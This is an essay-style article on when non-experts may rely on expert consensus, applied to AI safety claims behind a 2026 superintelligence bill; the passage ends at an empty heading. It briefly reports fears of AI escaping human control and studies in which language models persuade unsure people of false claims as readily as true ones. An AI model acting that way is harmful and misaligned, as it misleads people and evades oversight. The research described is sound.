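# Expert consensus as a basis for accepting technical claims one cannot check, and its application to AI safety theory

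## Why most technical belief rests on other people's word

Expert consensus is agreement on a stated claim by a large majority of the people competent to assess it. Most people's scientific and technical beliefs depend on it. Few people who accept that smoking causes lung cancer, or that the theory of relativity is correct, have examined the studies or worked through the equations, and many could not if they tried. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask when it is reasonable to accept a claim on the basis of expert agreement, without checking it. The question matters in AI safety because people who cannot check the field's technical claims have begun to draft laws based on them.

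On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders worried that a system smarter than humans could act independently of human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). He is not a computer scientist, and he had consulted people who know more. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) lists the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers Sanders invited to address senators on 16 September. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that Hinton told members of Congress behind closed doors that they had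 perhaps a year to act, and told reporters afterwards that AI would get out of control unless somebody slowed it down.

Philosophers would call what Hinton told them testimony, in the wide sense of any statement, spoken or written, that someone else takes as a reason to believe what it says. If Sanders believes it while Hinton holds the supporting reasons, Sanders is epistemically dependent on Hinton. He defers if he adopts Hinton's view, or moves towards it, because of who Hinton is and not because he has assessed the reasons. Sanders is also a non-expert, meaning someone who cannot assess the evidence for the claim at issue. A Nobel laureate in chemistry would probably be a non-expert here too.

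The reasoning behind the warning is part of AI safety theory, the general arguments and theorems about how advanced AI systems would behave and whether anyone could keep them safe. Much of it depends on alignment claims, which are claims that an AI system has, lacks or can be given the aims its developers intend. A developer would be making an alignment claim by assuring Sanders that a superintelligent system would do what its makers wanted.

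Sanders also appealed to expert consensus. When the bill was introduced, he said scientists "have been clear" that AI is an existential threat, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, goes further and makes consensus a condition for lifting a ban. Its more than 71,000 signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. A legislature that adopted this rule would have to find out whether experts agree on something that most legislators cannot assess.

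Sanders said that it doesn't take a genius to want to slow down, and he has a point. Anyone can follow the argument that a machine cleverer than its makers might not obey them. It is harder to judge how likely that is and whether engineers could prevent it, and on those questions he has to take other people's word.

### Hardwig's argument

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that there is nothing irrational about relying on other people's word. He starts with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including the link between smoking and cancer and the diagnosis of his own irregular heartbeat. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and much of it is accessible only to people with long training.

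Suppose an expert has good reasons to believe a claim and a non-expert does not. The non-expert may still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, for instance by knowing that the expert has carried out the inquiry the question requires. Hardwig argues that this is enough to make the non-expert's belief rational, even if the non-expert has made no inquiry, could never become competent to make one, cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not understand it. He uses his own beliefs about relativity as an example. After a long, unsuccessful struggle with freshman calculus, he doubted that any amount of effort would enable him to read the books that support what he believed about physics.

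The main argument for the thesis is a reductio. People in a complex society collectively know far more that bears on any belief than one person could learn. If rational belief required people to have the evidence themselves, they would be less rational in societies with more knowledge, which Hardwig finds absurd.

Hardwig argues that a non-expert cannot rationally refuse to defer to those he acknowledges as experts. A critic may object that a responsible person should study the matter wherever possible, and Kant made thinking for oneself a basic maxim for avoiding error. Hardwig replies that a talented person could escape dependence on any given expert but not on all of them, and that someone who tried would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Asking other doctors about one's doctor is sensible, but it means relying on more people. Hardwig allows that a non-expert may raise objections,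 but says the experts must judge them.

Hardwig allows exceptions. A non-expert may refuse to defer because the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or has given way to pressure from the field. Where experts disagree, the non-expert should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some non-rational basis. Hardwig adds an important condition in a footnote, that experts are less likely to be mistaken than other people when sustained inquiry is both necessary for settling the question and effective at settling it. Years of study plainly help a cardiologist read a heartbeat, but it is less clear that they help anyone predict how machines that nobody has yet built will behave. A non-expert who defers to experts about superintelligence is also assuming that study helps with such predictions.

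Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 paper in *Physical Review Letters*, three and a half pages long and with 99 authors, on how often a beam of high-energy photons produces particles that contain a charm quark. William Bugg, one of the authors, described the work to him. About 50 person-years went into building equipment and improving the Stanford accelerator, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places divided up the photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 in which charmed particles appeared. The West Coast group spent some 60 person-years analyzing about a third of the data. If the other groups worked at that pace, the whole experiment took around 280 person-years.

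So no single author could have produced the result. Hardwig adds that many of the 99 authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, and none could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for. It would also have been pointless for one person to repeat the work, since Bugg expected a better technique to overtake it within three years. Hardwig admits that the example is extreme, but it is less so for particle physics. Only five of the 42 articles on particles and fields that the journal published over three months of that year had a single author. Hardwig later added an example from mathematics, and Philip Kitcher built a model of how a research community should divide its labour.

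Still, the authors did not trust one another blindly. The people closest to the data wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue about the methods of analysis. Somebody had looked at each part. A chain of trust has to end in people who have examined the work themselves, and this limits Hardwig's attack on intellectual independence. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* defends thinking for oneself as an appropriate ideal for experts, whether or not it is one for everyone else.

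### What a hearer needs before believing

In Hardwig's account, the non-expert has good reasons to think the expert has done the work. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs such reasons and where they may come from.

Reductionists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls them, say that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The view goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century, though Hume also called reasoning from testimony necessary to human life (Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). His followers worry about gullibility. Without some such requirement, they argue, a person could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger merely because there was no reason to doubt the blog.

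Elizabeth Fricker, a leading modern defender of the requirement, ties it to expertise. In *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others* (2014), she holds that someone with no firm opinion on a topic should accept a speaker's view if and only if there are empirical grounds to think the speaker is an expert on it. Someone who already has a firm opinion should give it up only if they have grounds to think the speaker is *more* expert than they are.

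This is a demanding standard for technical claims. Sanders knows what Hinton's Nobel Prize signifies only because other people have told him, so treating the prize as evidence still relies on testimony. A friend's report that he has bought a puppy is easier to check, since one can go and see the dog. Visible success is perhaps the best ground a reductionist can offer a non-expert. Aircraft fly and telephones work, so the people who design them must know something. In AI, the visible success is in building capable systems, which is a weaker ground for trusting anyone's account of whether more capable ones would obey.

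Reductionism also faces general objections. To check Alice's word one may need Bill's, and to check Bill's one may need Carly's, and so on in a circle or without end. Small children have too little experience to have confirmed that their parents are reliable, yet they surely learn from them. And a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems entitled to believe the answer.

Non-reductionists take cases like these to show that a hearer has a default right to believe what people say, which lapses when there is reason for doubt. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held this view, and C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge are among its modern defenders. Reid thought that human beings are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some sense of when not to believe it. More recently, Richard Foley and Linda Zagzebski have argued that consistency requires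 us to trust other people as we trust ourselves, because we trust our own faculties without being able to prove them reliable, and other people have much the same faculties. Fricker denies that this follows. She says that we use our faculties to build up a picture of the people around us, and so learn that many of them are trustworthy about particular topics. On her view, we need no default right to believe them because this is ordinary empirical knowledge.

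The default right lets a non-expert like Sanders believe Hinton unless there is a reason for doubt. But in a public technical dispute there usually is one, such as a contrary opinion from another specialist or a financial interest. Reid's reasons also apply better to the traveller than to Sanders. A general disposition to tell the truth is a reason to think that Hinton is sincere, but only a weak reason to think that he is right about a question that sincere and able people could easily get wrong.

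The two accounts therefore differ less about technical claims than about directions to the hotel, since both sooner or later require the non-expert to have some indication that the speaker is competent on the particular question. They still differ about who bears the burden and whether that indication can itself come from testimony. Hardwig, a non-reductionist according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plainly thinks it can, since he would check on a cardiologist by asking other physicians. That seems right, because if people couldn't use testimony to identify experts, almost nobody would have justified beliefs about physics. Alvin Goldman's reply to Hardwig takes up the further question of how well non-experts can identify experts.

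### Whether an expert's word is evidence

One of Hardwig's claims has held up less well. He thought that a non-expert who takes an expert's word has a good reason to believe a claim but no *evidence* for it, where evidence is anything that counts towards establishing that the claim is true. He argued that the case for relativity gets no stronger when one more person learns that physicists have a case for it. He also argued that when two experts disagree, the first expert's evidence counts against the second's, but a bystander's trust in the first expert does not.

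Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, calls this the no-evidence thesis and rejects it, because a good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe something is itself evidence for it. The thesis is also hard to reconcile with the physics paper. If testimony is never evidence, the physicists often lacked evidence for their own conclusions, since they relied so much on one another's word. A non-expert who trusts them because they "have the evidence" would then often be trusting them for a false reason.

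Moretti, in *Evidence of expert’s evidence is evidence*, puts the reply in terms of probability. Let P be the claim, E the fact that an expert has asserted P, and K the proposition that the expert has evidence strong enough to support believing P. One thing is evidence for another, in the sense at issue, if learning it should raise one's probability for the other. Moretti then applies a theorem due to Shogenji and Roche, which needs three conditions:

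- Pr(K | E) > Pr(K): the assertion makes it more likely that the expert has the evidence.
- Pr(P | K) > Pr(P): the expert's having the evidence makes the claim more likely.
- Pr(P | E and K) ≥ Pr(P | K), and Pr(P | E and not-K) ≥ Pr(P | not-K): once it is settled whether the expert has the evidence, the assertion does not count against the claim.

It follows that Pr(P | E) > Pr(P), so the assertion is evidence for the claim. In the simplest case, where the third condition holds with equality, the size of the rise is

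Pr(P | E) − Pr(P) = [Pr(K | E) − Pr(K)] × [Pr(P | K) − Pr(P | not-K)].

Suppose a listener thinks it 20 per cent likely that the expert has such evidence before hearing the assertion and 80 per cent likely afterwards. She would give the claim a probability of 95 per cent if the expert had the evidence and 40 per cent if not. Her probability for the claim should then rise from 51 to 84 per cent. An expert's word may raise her probability only slightly if either factor in the formula is small. The first factor shrinks if the expert would have said the same thing without evidence. The second shrinks if what passes for strong evidence in the field is a poor guide to the truth. Hardwig makes this second point in another form in his footnote about effective inquiry.

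Moretti limits the argument to natural science and mathematics to exclude predictions that affect their own truth, such as a famous economist's forecast of a falling market. Some warnings about AI can also affect whether they come true. If Congress acts on Hinton's forecast, the forecast may fail because he made it. Claims about an existing system's aims don't usually affect their own truth.

Moretti concedes that Hardwig could reasonably reply that he meant evidence for the community as a whole. When Sanders comes to believe Hinton, Sanders gains a reason, but the world's total evidence about AI doesn't change. Moretti objects that this reading makes the no-evidence thesis much less interesting, and the thesis does look false when applied to individuals. The community reading is still useful because it implies that a claim does not become better supported as more people accept it on the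 same authority. Hardwig's main argument also doesn't need the no-evidence thesis. As he says himself, it requires only that the non-expert's reasons depend on the expert's.

### Being right, being justified and understanding

Asking whether to "trust the experts" can mean asking whether they are right, which depends on the world, or whether a non-expert is justified in believing them, which depends largely on what he has reason to think about them. Hardwig says that he can be justified even when they are wrong, since the best experts of the day have no guarantee of the final truth. He can also be unjustified when they are right, like someone who believes the anonymous blogger on a day when the blogger happens to be correct. Whether superintelligent machines turn out to be easy or impossible to control therefore won't settle whether Sanders had good grounds for listening to Hinton in 2026.

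A non-expert can have excellent reason to believe a true claim without understanding it. Hardwig imagines an eminent physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He checks the physicist's credentials and finds them unsurpassed, so he has excellent reason to believe the claim, which is true. But he has no idea what a quark is or what would count as a fundamental particle. He wonders whether a person in that state can be said to know the claim. Even if he does know it, he plainly does not understand it.

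Some philosophers hold that a hearer inherits the speaker's justification. On this view, if a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true, the friend's belief also rests on the proof. Even if this view is right, the friend would still not understand why the theorem is true.

Understanding a claim matters most when someone has to apply it, not just accept it. According to the Orlando Advocate, the Sanders bill defines superintelligence as AI that either exceeds human performance across most domains or has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. A system could meet one half of that definition and not the other. A legislator who has accepted on good authority that superintelligence would escape human control cannot tell from this alone whether the warning covers both kinds of system, and has to go back and ask.

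## How a non-expert can tell which experts to trust

Suppose a computer scientist as distinguished as Hinton tells Sanders that the danger is remote. Sanders should then, by Hardwig's rule, suspend belief or admit that he is choosing on a non-rational basis. Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a non-expert can sometimes choose between rival experts for good reasons without first learning the subject.

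Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to find true answers to new questions in it. The non-expert either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to use them. A default right to believe what people say does not help him choose between two experts who disagree, because it applies to both. He is like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime he did not see. The juror can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

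Goldman suggests five things that might help a non-expert decide which experts to trust: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, how people qualified to judge their expertise rate them (which includes their credentials), what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

### Watching experts argue

An expert's argument consists largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a non-expert cannot check. Even a non-expert who understands the evidence can seldom tell how strongly it supports the conclusion. But non-experts can follow a dispute. If one expert answers every point her rival makes, and the rival never answers hers, she has shown what Goldman calls dialectical superiority. A non-expert who cannot tell whether her answers are good can still infer that she probably knows more or has better methods, and so is more likely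 to be right.

But other things could explain her performance. Goldman concedes that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He says that rebuttals that convince a layperson show familiarity with the issues and skill in argument, and that an industry's paid spokesman can have both. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts also debate well.

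*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested whether people can find the truth by watching informed parties argue. Two language models (AI systems that produce text) argued in rounds for rival answers to a question before a less informed judge. The experimenters swapped the order of the answers to guard against a judge who tends to favour whichever comes first. More persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. That is encouraging for Goldman, but the format helps, because each debater faces an opponent who can expose its mistakes and who gets the same number of turns.

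When nobody argues the other side, a true claim may be no more persuasive than a false one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models argued for true or false claims in conversation with people. When people had little confidence in their own answers, false claims persuaded them as well as true ones did. These people most resemble Goldman's non-expert. Models did relatively worse with a false claim if the person was already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those confident answers were wrong. In the fourth experiment, arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders, possibly because the models were more persuasive whatever they argued for.

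In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

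Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had received about eight hours of coaching. The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among the better informed.

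These were opinions about policy, so the results don't show whether anyone moved closer to the truth, and no rival was present to respond. They still weaken the first of Goldman's tests. He already distrusted speed and polish, but the sign he thought better, a rival's failure to answer, also depends on how fast each side can produce points. Someone who writes five times as much as an opponent can easily make more claims than the opponent can answer, true or not. In a written dispute, argumentative skill is therefore a sign of expertise only if neither side had AI help or both had equally good help. The 2024 debates came close to meeting this condition, with a language model on each side.

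### Agreement, credentials and interests

A non-expert can often learn from the news which side most experts take, and infer that this side is probably right. Goldman objects that extra opinions add weight only if the people who hold them would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. This is hard for an outsider to check. Scientists rightly depend on one another, as Hardwig's 99 physicists did, and Levy points out that the healthy amount of dependence differs between fields. Climate contrarians, for example, accuse climate scientists of groupthink, and it takes detailed knowledge of the field to show that the accusation is wrong.

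Credentials are also a kind of agreement. On Goldman's account, awarding a doctorate certifies that the candidate has mastered the methods and accepts the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A non-expert can look up the degree and infer competence, but if the methods are bad, the degree shows only that its holder has learned them. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who found the real expertise of mental health professionals very doubtful despite their many credentials.

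In 2011, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed criteria for lay people assessing scientific testimony that rely more heavily on credentials. Levy says that anyone can apply them with a web search. From lowest to highest, they rank people with a first degree, a master's degree and a doctorate, then active researchers, then winners of major grants and awards. Anderson also looks for "epistemic responsibility", which includes being able to answer one's critics and so overlaps with Goldman's first test. She thinks that citizens can already tell reliable experts from unreliable ones, and that the difficulty is whether they are inclined to try. Her remedies are dialogue across party lines and exposure to a wider range of information.

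Anderson's ranking makes it easy to decide whom to trust when a blogger contradicts a climatologist, but it is less useful when both sides include highly ranked people. Levy's examples are Frederick Seitz, a president of the National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of industry-backed campaigns to spread doubt about science, and Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology and whose credentials opponents of Covid vaccines like to cite. Comparing Hinton's prizes with those of an equally decorated opponent would not help Sanders decide whom to trust.

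An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. If one expert stands to gain from her answer and her rival does not, Goldman thinks it reasonable to favour the rival, other things being equal. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. These figures are a good reason to check who paid for a study, though they don't prove that money biased anyone's judgment, since companies may sponsor studies of the drugs most likely to succeed.

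The inference fails when both sides have something to gain, or when a whole field does. Goldman worries that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. Climate contrarians make the same accusation, and many scientists' salaries do depend on winning grants. Levy doesn't think climate scientists are as compromised as their critics, but he doubts that a non-expert could establish this. The tobacco industry made it even harder for non-experts to judge whom to trust by funding genuine research into rarer causes of lung cancer.

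### Reading a track record

Goldman thinks that an expert's past success may be the best evidence a non-expert can get. He argues that people who cannot answer a field's questions themselves can still check some of an expert's past answers, because a statement they cannot check at one time may become easy to check later. In 2000, ordinary people could only have guessed whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly makes correct predictions of this kind, she must have some way of knowing that other people lack, even if they have no idea what it is.

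A non-expert can identify some experts by their results, such as a mechanic whose repairs work or the scientists who first landed a spacecraft on the moon. The landing is unlikely to have been luck, because very few of the possible sequences of steps would have succeeded. Once a non-expert has identified some experts, he has reason to trust the people they train and recommend, so track records can partly justify trust in credentials.

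Judging experts by their track records requires an outcome that outsiders can see and that everyone will count as success. In Levy's example, a driver whose mechanic replaces the brake pads can tell that the new pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Track records are harder to judge in public disputes. Experts still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality, so a non-expert has little hope of scoring their claims about the harms of Covid lockdowns. Nobody has a record of forecasting what superintelligent machines will do, although AI experts do have one of forecasting progress in their field.

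Even perfect records can mislead people. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulates a community of scientists who can all see one another's records, correctly scored. They are trying to estimate the bias of a coin, whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. At each step every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her probabilities for the six hypotheses, with an amount of random error that varies from one scientist to another. She then mixes the result with the average opinion of the colleagues who have the best records so far:

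P(H) = c × P(H from her own evidence) + (1 − c) × P(H from her colleagues)

The weight c varies between scientists, and so does the share of the community each one consults, from 5 to 50 per cent. A scientist's record is the average score of her past predictions. If she gave heads a 30 per cent chance, she scores 1 − (0.3 − 1)² = 0.51 when the coin lands heads and 1 − (0.3 − 0)² = 0.91 when it lands tails.

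Huang compared this community with one whose members rate each other in the same way but learn only from their own tosses (c = 1), averaging the results over 600 runs. In the community of isolated scientists, the most highly regarded members soon tended to be the most accurate. When scientists also learned from the colleagues with the best records, their beliefs were less accurate on average, and standing was a much weaker guide to a scientist's accuracy.

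This happens because early records are partly luck. The lucky scientists attract followers, and the community moves towards their opinions. After that, records are little help in telling who is more accurate. If the true bias is 0.7, a scientist who predicts 0.7 will outscore one who predicts 0.72 by only 0.0004 a toss on average, and it would take thousands of tosses to tell them apart reliably. Huang notes that identifying the best scientist also matters less once everyone has similar opinions, but by then they may all be somewhat wrong.

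Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made the scientists wait until the 51st toss before consulting anyone. It improved less when half of them chose their informants at random, because they sometimes listened to poor predictors. Neither remedy is easy to apply, because experiments are expensive and few scientists would volunteer to consult colleagues who are usually wrong. Bruner and Holman got a better result from a similar model, in which scientists learn slowly whom to consult and see only how their own sources performed. The harm in Huang's model therefore seems to come from how fast and how widely reputations spread. A non-expert who cannot score the scientists' records, and trusts those most admired by their colleagues, may be relying on scientists who owe their reputations to early luck.

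### Fields with no outside test

Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, calls an outcome that outsiders can judge a litmus test. For example, an axe-thrower either hits the target or misses. Aeronautical engineers pass as a group because aircraft fly, and this gives an outsider some reason to trust the profession's own ranking of its members. Other fields rarely or never produce such an outcome. Theoretical physicists have no litmus test, but an outsider can trust nuclear engineers because their reactors work, and trust the physicists because the engineers depend on their results. Kitcher calls this indirect calibration.

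In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen considers fields that have neither a test of their own nor a link to a field that has one. In these "cognitive islands", which likely include morality and aesthetics, it takes expertise to recognise expertise. Michael Cholbi had argued that moral experts are useless because the people who need their advice cannot identify them. Nguyen replies that most people who want moral advice already know something about morality. They may notice that a friend reaches the same conclusions as they do but faster, or keeps making arguments they come to accept on reflection. Either would be a good reason to consult the friend.

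Using one's own beliefs to choose experts works only for people whose judgment is fairly good to begin with. An enraged racist looking for moral guidance will choose a more fanatical racist, who will confirm his opinions and perhaps explain them better than he could. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can form whenever people choose experts based on their beliefs, rely on those experts to check the same beliefs, and have no independent way to catch a mistake, even if they are careful and sincere. Without an independent check, two people with opposed views also cannot use experts to settle their dispute, because they will choose different ones.

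Nguyen sees no easy solution. One proposal is to be open to influence from everyone instead of choosing whom to trust. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, this promoted the most stubbornly held beliefs unless he assumed that confident people were usually right.

AI safety theory draws on mathematics and computer science, which outsiders can test to some extent, but indirect calibration requires the tested field to depend on the untested one. A chatbot would work just as well if every prediction about superintelligence were wrong, so its success is not evidence for those predictions. AI safety theory may be more like high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which Nguyen describes as a "cognitive swamp", meaning that it is hard but not impossible for outsiders to check.

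### Whether the tests themselves require expertise

Levy thinks the problem extends well beyond islands. He accepts that Goldman's five tests identify real signs of reliability and that people use them, but he denies that they can solve the problem for someone who doesn't know whom to trust or who trusts the wrong people. Judging whether a consensus is independent enough, or whether grants corrupt research as much as oil company money does, requires expertise that the non-expert lacks. Levy compares the attempt to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field passes judgment on a question in another. Philosophers regard trespassers as unreliable, and he sees no reason to expect people with no expertise to do better.

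According to Levy, people use tests of expertise to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust the people they appoint, and a climate sceptic does the same with the institutions he trusts. Both pay attention to credentials, but the sceptic goes wrong because he started by trusting the wrong institutions. Levy thinks that checking more diligently would not help him.

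A reviewer of Levy's paper objected that outsiders can look for long lines of training and citation, which genuine experts have and impostors lack. Levy replies that this exposes cranks, but not sophisticated imitators who have real degrees and blame gatekeeping for their isolation. He concedes more than he suggests, because if the tests exclude cranks, they do some of what Goldman wanted, and Levy's argument applies only to the remaining disputes. Goldman called the non-expert's situation "often daunting" and did not claim to have a method for resolving every dispute.

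Track records are a better answer to Levy. Anyone can see whether an eclipse arrives on time, even if she distrusts astronomical institutions. Levy says that clear records tend to end disputes, so people who are still arguing seldom have one to consult. This is plausible for climate change and lockdowns. But it also means that track records have already settled many disputes, and they may settle newer ones as results come in.

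Levy may also be asking too much. A non-expert's view of which expert has the worse conflict of interest is no doubt less reliable than an insider's, but it could still be better than chance. His main reason for thinking otherwise is that both sides in lasting disputes use the tests. This shows that the tests sometimes fail, but to show that they don't help in such disputes, he would need evidence that people who use them choose no better than people who don't, and he offers none.

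Levy's case is strongest for disputes like the one Sanders would face, where both sides have eminent people and possible biases, and there is no outcome yet to compare with their predictions. In such disputes, he would rather improve the signals that reach non-experts than teach non-experts to read them. When buyers and sellers became strangers, personal reputation stopped guaranteeing the quality of goods, and trade associations, stock exchanges and government regulation began to do so instead. Levy wants similar arrangements to make genuine experts more prominent than charlatans, although he admits that whoever ran them would be tempted to abuse the power.

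## How far expert opinion and expert agreement should move belief

A non-expert who has found somebody worth trusting still has to decide how firmly to believe her. Suppose a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 per cent. A listener who trusts her fully, and knows nothing about the weather that she doesn't, should presumably think rain 70 per cent likely too. Philosophers call a degree of confidence like this a credence, and the listener is following a deference rule:

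P(claim | expert's credence is x) = x

Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, uses "strong deference" for the view that a listener who learns that an expert's credence is x should adopt x as his own. A listener who practises weak deference treats the expert's opinion as a piece of evidence, and gives it only as much weight as his reasons for thinking her reliable justify.

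The deference rule suits a forecaster whose probabilities match how often the events happen. If it has rained on only half of the days to which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, the listener should put the chance at 50 per cent when she says 70. He should also depart from the rule when he knows something she doesn't, such as that black clouds have gathered since she made the forecast.

Ward's example of misplaced deference is *R v Dallagher*, an English murder case. A witness told the jury that he was "absolutely convinced" that a mark on the victim's window came from the defendant's ear. The judge told the jurors that they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. The Court of Appeal later ordered a retrial, and the case collapsed when DNA from the mark turned out not to be the defendant's. The jurors may have had grounds to think the witness knew more about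 ear prints than they did, which was a reason to prefer his guess to their own. But Ward argues that ear-print analysis was then so primitive that nothing could have entitled a jury to share his certainty.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Zagzebski defends a form of strong deference that she adapted from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Lackey sets out the view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* to attack it. According to Zagzebski, an authority's opinion on a claim gives the listener a preemptive reason, which replaces his other reasons for and against the claim. He still has those reasons but no longer weighs them. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against his hurry to get home.

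Raz argues for replacement on the basis of track records. Suppose a man knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does, but he still thinks each question through for himself and then adds some weight to the authority's answer. He is wrong as rarely as the authority when he ends up agreeing with it, but as often as he ever was when he still disagrees, so he would have done better to follow the authority every time.

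Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey objects that authorities sometimes say absurd things. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and she allows the patient to stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can only notice the absurdity by comparing the prescription with what he already knows about pills, and Zagzebski has told him not to weigh that knowledge. Lackey also points out that the track-record argument doesn't require a person to replace his own reasons with the authority's word. He could keep them but give the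 authority's word so much weight that it always settled what he believed, and he would do just as well. He could do better by following the authority except when he knew the authority was wrong.

Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh along with everything else, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses for both sides. An adviser should be able to explain her opinion and answer questions about it, and Lackey thinks a listener can judge how well she does this even when he can't tell who is right. That may make good advisers easier to find, but a clear explanation is a doubtful sign of accuracy, for the same reasons that winning a debate is.

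A calculation shows how much the two views differ in practice. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely at the outset. The expert is right 90 per cent of the time, and the listener's own reasoning is right 60 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

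- Expert right, listener wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- Expert wrong, listener right: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

P(expert right | they disagree) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 0.86

If they had agreed, the probability would have been 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93 per cent. The listener should therefore side with the expert in either case. If he weighs the evidence correctly, he will give the same answers as someone who defers completely, but he will also know which answers are less certain. This matters if he should act only when he is at least 90 per cent sure.

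This method gives a sensible answer in the pill case. Suppose the patient is 99.9 per cent reliable about whether 4,000 pills an hour would harm him, and he disagrees with a doctor who is 90 per cent reliable. He should then give the doctor's answer a probability of about 1 per cent.

However, Raz is right about people who get the weights wrong. If the listener with 60 per cent reliability tossed a coin whenever he and the expert disagreed, he would be right only 75 per cent of the time. If he overrated himself and always followed his own judgment, he would be right 60 per cent of the time. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, says the usual case for replacement is that people are overconfident, so a simple policy of deferring may serve them better than weighing, which they will probably do badly. He finds this argument most plausible for people who are not competent to judge the evidence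 at all, such as an untrained person reading raw climate data. He also thinks absurd testimony is less of a worry when most experts agree, since they seldom agree on anything absurd and many scientific truths sound absurd at first.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI systems that outperform human experts in a particular field, such as reading medical scans. He rejects replacement because many of these systems give no reasons. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has nothing left to examine if the diagnosis looks wrong. Lange says that a user should withhold or revisit deference in any of four situations:

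- The question lies outside the field in which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of the four situations arises, the user should adopt the system's answer, whatever she thought beforehand. Lange calls this adding the system's output to one's own reasons, but it is closer to replacing them than that description suggests.

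His last condition also explains when the figure of 86 per cent applies. The listener's disagreement lowered the probability from 90 per cent because his errors were independent of the expert's, so he might have caught something she missed. If she has already considered everything he knows, and understood it better, his disagreement is not evidence that she made a mistake, and the probability stays at 90 per cent. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) compares the non-expert's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the atomic clock learns practically nothing more from the sundial.

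### The dispute over epistemic modesty

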